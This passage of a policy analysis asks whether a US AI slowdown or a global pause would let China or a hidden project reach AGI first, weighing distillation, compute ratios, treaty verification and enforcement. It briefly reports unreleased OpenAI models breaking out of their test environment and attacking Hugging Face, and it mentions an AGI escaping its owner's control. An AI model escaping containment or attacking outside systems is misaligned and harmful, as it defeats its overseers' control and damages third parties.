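These estimates are quite uncertain. DeepSeek had full access to the model it copied, which was its own, so the experiment can't show how much an outsider could extract from Claude or ChatGPT. Most of the evidence about the scale of copying comes from the American companies. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using over 24,000 accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges, and in September 2026 it reported that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, so it has an interest in showing that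 the problem is large. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

### Why the compute estimates differ

*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one. An August 2026 report from IFP puts it at about ten to one. These figures don't really conflict with the 16-fold advantage, because they compare different things.

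| US advantage | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 times | The two sides' production of AI computing power | IFP |
| About 16 times | The top US labs and the Chinese labs | IFP, via ChinaTalk |
| About 10 times | Compute to which each country has access | IFP |
| About 9 times | The two countries' AI compute | Parrack |
| About 3.5 times | One leading US lab and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

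The US has a much smaller advantage over China in access to chips than in chip production, because China can buy or rent chips that it doesn't make. The top US labs' advantage over Chinese labs may be larger than the national advantage, because they control a larger share of US compute than Chinese labs do of China's.

The estimated effect of distillation depends on which compute ratio is used. A single lab usually trains each model, so the lab-to-lab ratio is arguably the right one. At three and a quarter months per doubling, a 3.5-fold advantage gives a lead of only about six months, which is nearly the whole measured gap and would mean that distillation contributed very little. But some strong Chinese models come from companies with far less compute than that ratio implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in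 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It's hard to see how such companies could stay within seven months of the frontier without outside help, so IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is plausible, though the true figure could be a few months higher or lower.

### How long a lead lasts

If both countries move at constant speeds, and the follower is faster, a simple formula gives the time until it draws level:

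**time to overtake = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)**

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead over China, measured in months of progress at the United States' normal pace. If the United States slows to half that pace while China continues at the full pace, China gains half a month of progress every month and catches up after 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months. China would catch up in seven months if the United States stopped completely, and in 70 months if the United States slowed by only 10%.

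Even if China would eventually catch up with a United States that halved its speed, the United States might still build AGI first. If AGI is six months of normal progress beyond the best American model, a half-speed United States gets there in 12 months, and China, which has 13 months of progress to make, gets there a month later. If AGI is 12 months of progress away, the United States needs 24 months and China only 19. With these numbers, the United States would lose the race by halving its speed only if AGI is more than seven months of progress away.

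### What China loses when America slows

So far China's speed has stayed the same whatever the United States does. ChinaTalk thinks this is a mistake, and compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. It calls the resulting advantage "drafting", which includes distillation but also several other ways of benefiting from a leader's work:

- A follower can use methods that the leader has already shown to work, and skip the failed experiments.
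- Specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) often become far cheaper within months of their first sale.
- Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Researchers read one another's blog posts and talk at parties.

A rival can even get its idea of what to build from the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that, without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

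ChinaTalk describes the real American lead as seven months plus X, where X is what Chinese labs gain from American advances. IFP's figure for distillation alone is 6.5 months, which brings the total to about 13.5. This total may be the better number to use in the formula, because Chinese labs have less to copy as they catch up and would have nothing new to copy if they drew level. They would have to cover most of the 13.5 months with their own resources.

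The table shows how long the American lead would last under each assumption, if Chinese labs could otherwise progress at a speed of 1.

| US speed | China's speed unaffected | China loses all the benefits of drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 months | 135 months |
| 75% | 28 months | 54 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 27 months |
| Stopped | 7 months | 13.5 months |

The truth is probably between the two columns, because Chinese labs would keep the data and ideas they already had. A lab that has saved 100 million answers from Claude can keep training on them after Anthropic stops work.

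Some experts compare Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison is too strong, since a lab that has nobody to copy can still do its own research, only more slowly. But some people in the Chinese industry share the worry behind it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he said that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the Americans. (Another report gave a different motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.)

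American labs are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to harvest it. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests a fall of 90–99% in the data that distillers collect. If these defences last, Chinese labs should fall further behind, but X would then be close to zero and an American slowdown would deprive them of little. Blocking distillation and giving Chinese labs fewer new models to copy are two ways for the United States to gain the same 6.5 months, so doing both wouldn't double the gain.

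The defences may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding the reasoning also protects less when a model is writing software, because the user can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. This gap may be important because AI research is mostly software work and, in ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have copied most in coding and are closest to the frontier there.

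### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

ChinaTalk considers two ways in which the United States might slow AI. In the first, the government restricts what labs can put into research, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Each doubling of the US compute advantage adds three and a quarter months to the expected lead, before any drafting. If the top US labs gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold and the lead would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If they gave up three quarters, 6.5 months would be left. Either loss would happen only once, as long as the labs' remaining compute kept growing as fast as China's. A law that froze their compute would shrink the lead much more, because the United States would lose another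 three and a quarter months every time Chinese compute doubled.

The loss from limiting automated research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much such research speeds up progress. IFP found mixed evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had put capabilities on a new, higher trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. If automation is having little effect so far, the United States would lose little by limiting it now, but the loss might grow steeply later.

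In the second scenario, labs keep building but spend longer testing each model before releasing it. Suppose drafting is worth about six months to China, and US labs hold their models back for an extra six. Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, delaying releases would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it.

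The gap between publicly available American and Chinese models could narrow for a while if American companies released nothing new, because Chinese labs could keep learning from the models already on sale and might come close to the best of them. Politicians who judged the race by public leaderboards would think China was catching up, even if it wasn't. The American companies would also lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

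A more serious problem with the second scenario is that, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Its reasoning supports this fairly well for modest restrictions, but it depends heavily on X, the least certain number in the calculation.

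### Forethought's case that America can afford pacing

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and considers only whether it would damage American national security. Under pacing, labs would continue to deploy AI but slow their research, perhaps under a cap on research compute. He argues that America's main advantage over China is its compute, and that a lead of a few months in research matters less.

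More compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a US lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. The speed-up is thus roughly the square root of the compute advantage (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

If a Chinese lab that had caught up with an American lab could manage only about 53% of the American lab's full speed, the American lab could slow to that speed without falling behind, using only about 29% of its compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast, and could spend the rest of its compute on safety, security or serving customers.

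The result depends on which organisations are competing. China's government might persuade or force its companies to pool their chips, which would leave a single American lab with an advantage much smaller than 3.5 to one, or none. The American labs could also pool theirs, but then Parrack's calculation of what one lab can spare would no longer apply.

His second argument would hold even if the two countries' models became equally good. With nine times the compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers. If China spent half of its one unit of compute on research and the United States spent the same amount out of its nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Lennart Heim had made the related point in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than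 any single training run. A country short of chips can use them to train one impressive model but then have too few to run many copies of it.

More AI workers would certainly help a country economically, and probably in most kinds of military competition. They would help less where attack is much easier than defence. IFP believes biological weapons are such a case, because attackers mostly need information and know-how, which AI can supply, whereas defenders need factories and stockpiles. Nine times as many AI systems might not make up for a slow vaccine supply chain.

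Parrack also argues that pacing may slow a company down less than it seems to, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might avoid some of these. But a company that races and sometimes has to stop might still be faster overall, and Parrack calls his analysis preliminary.

Parrack's strongest point may be that if Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would lose its lead immediately, however fast it was moving. He thinks American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state and would need help. Slower research would give them time to improve their security before they have something even more valuable to steal. But they would have to use the time for that, and each month of poor security gives thieves another chance.

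### A full stop is different

Both analyses are about a United States that slows down but keeps doing research, so they give little support to the idea that a country could stop and stay ahead. An advantage in compute can't keep a lab ahead if the lab isn't using it for research, and if the United States halted training, it could only run more copies of the models it already had.

If the estimates above are right, China would reach the current American level between seven and 13.5 months after US labs stopped completely, or between nine and 15.5 months if those labs have another two months of unreleased progress. Chinese progress might then slow because the labs would have nobody to follow, but they would have the best models in the world. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead after a six-month stop, might lose it after a year-long stop, and would almost certainly lose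 it under PauseAI's open-ended stop if China ignored it.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also separates the concrete rules safety advocates want from a complete pause. It estimates that those rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, which is tiny compared with a tenfold lead in compute. Under the formula, if the rules slowed America by 2%, China would need 350 months to close a seven-month gap, even if drafting made no difference.

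### Algorithms and home-made chips

Chinese labs might overcome their shortage of compute by using what they have more efficiently. DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that made it famous for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on efficiency, including a DeepSeek method called Multi-head Latent Attention. These achievements make it unlikely that China would stop making progress without American models to copy.

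Better algorithms are a weaker reason to think that China would pull ahead. Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find them faster, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. US labs can also adopt the methods that Chinese labs publish. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan listed limited capital and export controls among the constraints on Chinese labs, particularly start-ups.

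Chinese-made chips are a minor concern for a country that slows down for a year or two, but a major one for a country that means to stop for a decade. For now, Chinese labs depend on foreign chips, some of them in rented data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it lost some of that access after the United States tightened its rules. DeepSeek is trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's Ascend chips and has been adapting its software to run on them. But if IFP is right that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power, China would need about six years to reach parity even if its output doubled every year relative to America's.

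### If AI takes over the research

The formula assumes steady speeds, but that could change if AI did most AI research itself. A lab with better AI would then improve its AI faster, and a small lead could grow quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead will matter. If he is right, the United States shouldn't be reassured that losing its lead would take 14 or 27 months, because the outcome might depend on who was ahead at one particular moment.

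Suppose the United States restricts automated research, so that its labs progress at half their current speed, and Chinese labs then automate their own research and progress five times as fast as American labs do today. China would gain 4.5 months on the United States every month and close a seven-month gap in about a month and a half. That might be too little time for Congress to notice the problem and change the law.

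This example is favourable to China, since running many AI researchers takes compute as well as good software. It also assumes that Chinese labs could automate research even though US labs are ahead and have chosen not to. US labs would probably be able to automate research first, and could prepare to do so if China did. But that plan only works if the US can see what Chinese labs are doing, and IFP thinks US intelligence agencies need to get better at this.

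People also disagree about whether being first would be decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable, and cites data from the coding tool Cursor, whose most-used model changed almost every month in 2025. This is good evidence that a brief lead in today's models doesn't give a company lasting control of the market. It's much weaker evidence about AGI, because none of those models could do most of the work of an AI lab.

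### How large a lead is enough

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, went to Washington and asked people who held this view how big the lead would have to be. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that in practice they seemed to want as large a lead as possible.

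Qian thinks Americans discount the measured gap because they believe China has other advantages that will soon make a difference. She considers several of these and finds they would matter little during a period of pacing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into compute. It has many talented researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Its surveillance data are of limited use for the specialised training that now drives progress at the frontier.

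Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of about a year, but less so for one that lasts long enough for China to build chip factories or for researchers to move in search of more interesting work. She is probably also right that a longer lead wouldn't settle the matter, because if American officials won't say how many months they need, a lead of 13 months could seem as precarious to them as one of seven.

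## Whether a secret project could finish first under a global ban

A country that ignores its rivals' pause still has to catch up with them. If every country has signed a treaty and stopped, a secret project has no rival to overtake and only has to build AGI before other countries discover it and shut it down. The danger depends on how long the project needs, how long it stays hidden, and how quickly other countries act after discovering it.

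PauseAI thinks large projects would be hard to hide, because governments can track sales of GPUs (the chips most developers use to train AI) and because big clusters need special buildings and a huge amount of energy. That is probably true of a project with 100,000 chips, but it's much less clear for one with 1,000. Smaller clusters also become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

### Why a treaty would control chips

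An AI developer needs algorithms, data, skilled staff and computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm, and researchers can change jobs, but chips are physical objects that come from very few factories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants a halt lasting decades if necessary. They note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they left the factory.

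PauseAI adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control this supply chain well enough to keep chips away from uncooperative states. This claim is more convincing for North Korea than for China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Inspectors could monitor Chinese factories under a treaty only if China let them in.

Counting only new chips also leaves out the millions that people already own. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total, so Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips too.

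### How detection would work

MIRI's draft would give each country 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register listing the chips, their locations and, where possible, their serial numbers. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar system for nuclear material, in which states declare how much they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check those accounts on site.

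A register omits whatever its owner chose not to declare, so other countries would need independent evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest several sources:

- Sales records reveal who has bought chips in the past few years. Inspectors can compare the purchases with the register and ask where any missing chips went.
- An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can pick out the transmission lines, the substation and the waste heat.
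- Inspectors can visit a suspicious building within 24 hours of the treaty's council calling for it. A large data centre is unmistakable from the inside.
- Data centres depend on researchers, hardware suppliers, technicians and air-conditioning engineers, any of whom might talk. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.
- Intelligence agencies would keep spying. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, so neither would have to rely on the treaty's staff.

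Satellites and electricity data are most useful for the biggest sites. For a cluster of 100 chips, the draft relies more on sales records, black-market monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent large training runs while still letting a data centre serve customers. MIRI's team wants inspectors permanently on site at first, because it expects remote monitoring that can withstand a capable government to take another two to five years to develop.

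It is harder to tell whether a finished model is doing AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models weren't obviously good enough for this to matter. Less than a year later, employees of the leading labs warned that AI might soon automate AI research. If they are right, a treaty would have to monitor how people use AI as well as who trains it, which the draft acknowledges would be more invasive.

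The draft is also oddly weak against the two most capable suspects, the United States and China. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so each could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A government that vetoed an inspection would look guilty, but its rivals would have to act on suspicion.

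### How large a hidden project could be

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They base these judgements on the size, power use and supply chains of data centres, and nobody has tested the judgements against a government trying to cheat.

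The table compares these judgements with the time each cluster would need. MIRI's team calculates that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. The last two columns assume that AGI takes 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times PauseAI's limit. The 10²⁷ figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real number. The final column also assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a small project does best to wait for better methods before starting its main training run.

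| H100-equivalents | Chance of finding it, according to MIRI | Time to 10²⁴ operations (MIRI's limit) | Time to AGI if methods stand still | Time to AGI if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 0.1 days | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 117 days | 317 years | 6.2 years |
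| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 1,980 years | 7.9 years |

A secret project that needs to finish within a few years has to be large enough for satellites to detect, unless algorithms keep improving. If they do, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in about four years, and inspectors might not find it. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the cluster each year, it would have about a 65% chance of finishing undetected, compared with about 4% if algorithms stopped improving. The ban on algorithm research may therefore matter more than the quality of the satellites.

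MIRI's draft also sets a timetable for governments to register clusters: those with 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10, those with 100 by day 100, and the smallest in the second year. But this timetable is for governments looking for chips within their own borders, so it's a poor guide to how long foreigners would need to find a project that its own government was protecting.

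Smuggling is some evidence of how many chips a register might miss. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and about as much as xAI had at the time. On MIRI's figures, that many chips working together could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under three weeks.

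The smuggled chips probably aren't being used together, though. Chips that smugglers hid from American officials may be in ordinary commercial data centres, which satellites can see and the Chinese government can find. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose much of its value during a long pause unless someone kept replenishing it. The estimate means that inspectors can't assume sales records are complete, but it doesn't show how large a secret project is likely to be.

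### Whether small groups would need another decade

PauseAI claims that non-state groups are unlikely to gather the resources to train an AGI in secret "for at least a decade" after large companies become able to build one. It doesn't explain how it arrived at a decade, but readers can check the claim against how fast algorithms improve.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold in about 6.3 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3), or in about 3.9 years if it fell sixfold each year. So if a company needed a million chips to train the first AGI, a group with a thousand chips could do it in the same amount of time four to six years later. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is a lot for a terrorist group but not for a rich criminal organisation or an eccentric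 billionaire.

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. PauseAI's figure of a decade is therefore right if the company needs a million chips and the group can get only about 17, which is close to the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the factor is 60 million, and a decade looks much too long.

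A small group would need expert staff as well as compute, and Scher and colleagues quote Amazon's David Luan as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. But a group that stole a finished model wouldn't need to train one. A decade is possible, but six years is at least as reasonable an estimate if research continues at its recent pace.

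A pause would probably slow that pace, even without a ban on research. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so without large experiments some improvements would arrive later or not at all. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research whose results they couldn't use. If the improvement fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold reduction would take 17 years instead of 6.3.

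MIRI's draft would go further and ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Without that ban, its limit on unmonitored clusters would soon be obsolete. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after about two and a half years a single H100 could do work that takes 16 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary improvement.

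PauseAI also wants to pause improvements in algorithms and hardware, and admits that software is harder to trace. Its page quotes a warning that GPUs could keep doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, that would cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold in five years.

Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring the people who now build frontier models might be feasible. They concede that a project based on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

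### How the treaty designs differ

PauseAI and MIRI want roughly the same thing, but MIRI's limits are much stricter. MIRI's draft treaty sets the training limit at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's, and would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The tenfold difference equals about two years of algorithmic progress. MIRI's limit is below what DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024, so the treaty would forbid repeating training runs that have already happened.

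In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "pause button" that relies more on the chips themselves. One of the paper's eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, is from PauseAI. The pause button would combine hardware that limits how much computing a chip can do, a system for tracing chips from the factory onwards, and laws on who may make or buy them. To limit computing, for example, an authority would issue each chip a licence for a fixed number of operations. Once the chip had used them up, it would stop until the owner obtained a new licence.

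Chip licensing would be very useful against a secret project because a missing chip would eventually stop working, whereas a register would only show inspectors that it was missing. But most of the hardware isn't ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a simple version could arrive within a year through updates to the chips' built-in software, but they rate its tamper resistance as low. A stronger version, which seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors it, needs several years of research.

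| | PauseAI | Pause button | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁵ operations, a trillion parameters, or capabilities beyond GPT-4 | Adjustable, with 10²⁵ operations as one possible start | 10²⁴ operations, with approval needed above 10²² |
| Main safeguard against secret projects | Tracking GPU sales and spotting large sites | Licensed chips, a chip registry and audits | Inspectors on site, a register of clusters and intelligence agencies |
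| Ready now? | Partly | Audits and export controls, but not secure chips | Mostly, according to its authors |
| Who is in charge | An international agency | One or more new international bodies | The United States and China, each with a veto |

Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulators often consider a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters. That is about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times MIRI's limit of 16. A treaty with the higher threshold would be far easier to enforce, but it would not cover any of the clusters that might go undetected.

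*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares five families of possible agreement and examines how countries could verify each one. It doesn't advocate a particular treaty. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the study, it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. That makes it a better test of whether verification is possible than a plan that assumes willing governments.

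Each side has secrets it won't give up, a problem that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative emphasises more than the pause proposals do. An inspector who can see everything on a chip could learn about a company's methods or a military's plans. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let states and firms prove compliance without exposing such secrets. If so, governments might accept more intrusive checks, but the most acceptable form of verification then depends on tools that nobody has yet used between hostile powers.

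### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. It then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

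A major power broke a treaty on a huge scale, and no senior insider exposed it until 14 years after the convention took effect in 1975. In the example above, a secret AGI project with 1,000 chips would need less than a third of that time. The Soviet programme also continued for over a decade after the Sverdlovsk leak, which suggests that suspicion doesn't automatically lead to enforcement. The case supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, because Pasechnik told the West things that its satellites had missed.

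The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make a secret AGI project look harder. The convention had no system for checking compliance, so the Soviet Union never had to deceive inspectors on site. A fermenter can produce vaccines or weapons and uses little power, whereas a data centre with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city. The Soviet programme also didn't need a component that only a few foreign factories could make.

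AI research is more like biology, because researchers in both fields can do valuable work in ordinary buildings, and much of that work has harmless uses. The Soviet case therefore gives more reason to doubt a ban on algorithms than a limit on chips.

Late discovery would be more dangerous with AGI than it was with the Soviet weapons, which didn't decide the Cold War. If the first AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, or escaped its owner's control, discovering the project a year after it had succeeded would be too late to help.

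Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly running a biological weapons programme too. The Americans had given theirs up in 1969. Inspections might have convinced some of the Soviet scientists that it had ended, so verification can reduce the motive for cheating as well as the opportunity.

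### Sanctions, sabotage and war

Once inspectors have found a secret project, somebody has to stop it. PauseAI thinks economic sanctions may be enough, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. Under MIRI's draft, countries would similarly begin, in normal cases, with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a country could use "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

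The draft treaty limits these attacks. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other signatories would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. But a country that never signed would not be bound by that promise, and one that had just broken the treaty might not keep it.

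Sanctions have a poor record of stopping governments that are determined to build a weapon. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Force has sometimes delayed such programmes. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while some of the states most capable of building AGI have hundreds or thousands.

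Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain even these states. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then strike data centres if those failed. Because each state would expect this, none would have much to gain from seeking dominance.

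Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require a treaty, so it could apply to countries that refuse to sign one. But a state can't sabotage a data centre that it hasn't found, so the threat is more useful against a country that openly leaves the treaty than against the secret project that PauseAI fears. The threat could even give a government another reason to keep its project secret.

Critics of enforcement worry that it could start a war. The attacked state might retaliate, especially if it didn't believe the attacker would stop at data centres. The attacker could also be wrong about which site houses a secret project. Suppose one of 200 suspicious sites does, and intelligence services identify the real one 90% of the time but also accuse each innocent site 5% of the time. They would accuse about ten innocent sites on average, and an accused site would have only about an 8% chance of housing the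 project. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 in the belief that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles.

Inspections greatly reduce this risk, because inspectors can check a suspected site before anyone bombs it. That makes the apparent veto in MIRI's draft more serious, since a great power could block an inspection that would have shown it was complying. Suspicion alone could also destroy the treaty, even without an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

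Whether threatening force is worthwhile depends on how dangerous AGI is. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone may accept a small chance of war to prevent it from being built, while someone who puts the risk at 1% will probably want to know why that risk justifies bombing a nuclear power.

### Dean Ball's questions

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has asked pause advocates five questions about how a bilateral agreement between the United States and China would work. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces them. MIRI's draft appeared four months earlier but addresses most of the questions.

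Ball first asks what condition would end the pause, who would decide whether the world had met it, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. PauseAI wants a broad consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Neither proposal gives the specific metric Ball wants. The draft is clearer about disagreement, since the pause would continue unless both countries agreed to lift it. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger clusters first. In practice, the United States and China would each have a veto over the future of the other's AI industry.

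Ball then asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories, data centres and AI labs in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports to stop them from leaving. MIRI's draft would ban the funding of prohibited research and largely prevent sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. That is narrower than general capital controls, but a government would still have to monitor some foreign investment. The draft doesn't mention revoking passports. It would track researchers' jobs and punish illegal work, and MIRI also points to the international centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment in the 1990s. Well-paid alternatives might keep most researchers at home, though a few determined ones could do a lot of damage.

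His fourth question is how advocates deal with the fact that autocracies commonly use such controls. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the draft's powers, and propose narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is weaker than it looks because it applies to a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and their main reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to build one that would. A critic who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon could also reasonably object to accepting certain surveillance to prevent a tyranny that might never happen.

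Finally, Ball asks whether the agreement should therefore cover every country that could host large data centres. Pause advocates agree that it should. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years. They think the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join.

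## Why a non-cooperative developer's AGI might be worse

PauseAI expects a bad outcome if a secret project finishes first or a country overtakes a rival that has paused, but it doesn't explain why. The developer might skimp on safety to finish sooner, or use an AGI that obeys it to dominate other people. It might work in secret, where outsiders couldn't spot its mistakes. Its rivals might also attack it for fear of losing. How much these risks matter depends partly on whether anyone can control superintelligence.

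### Cutting corners to win

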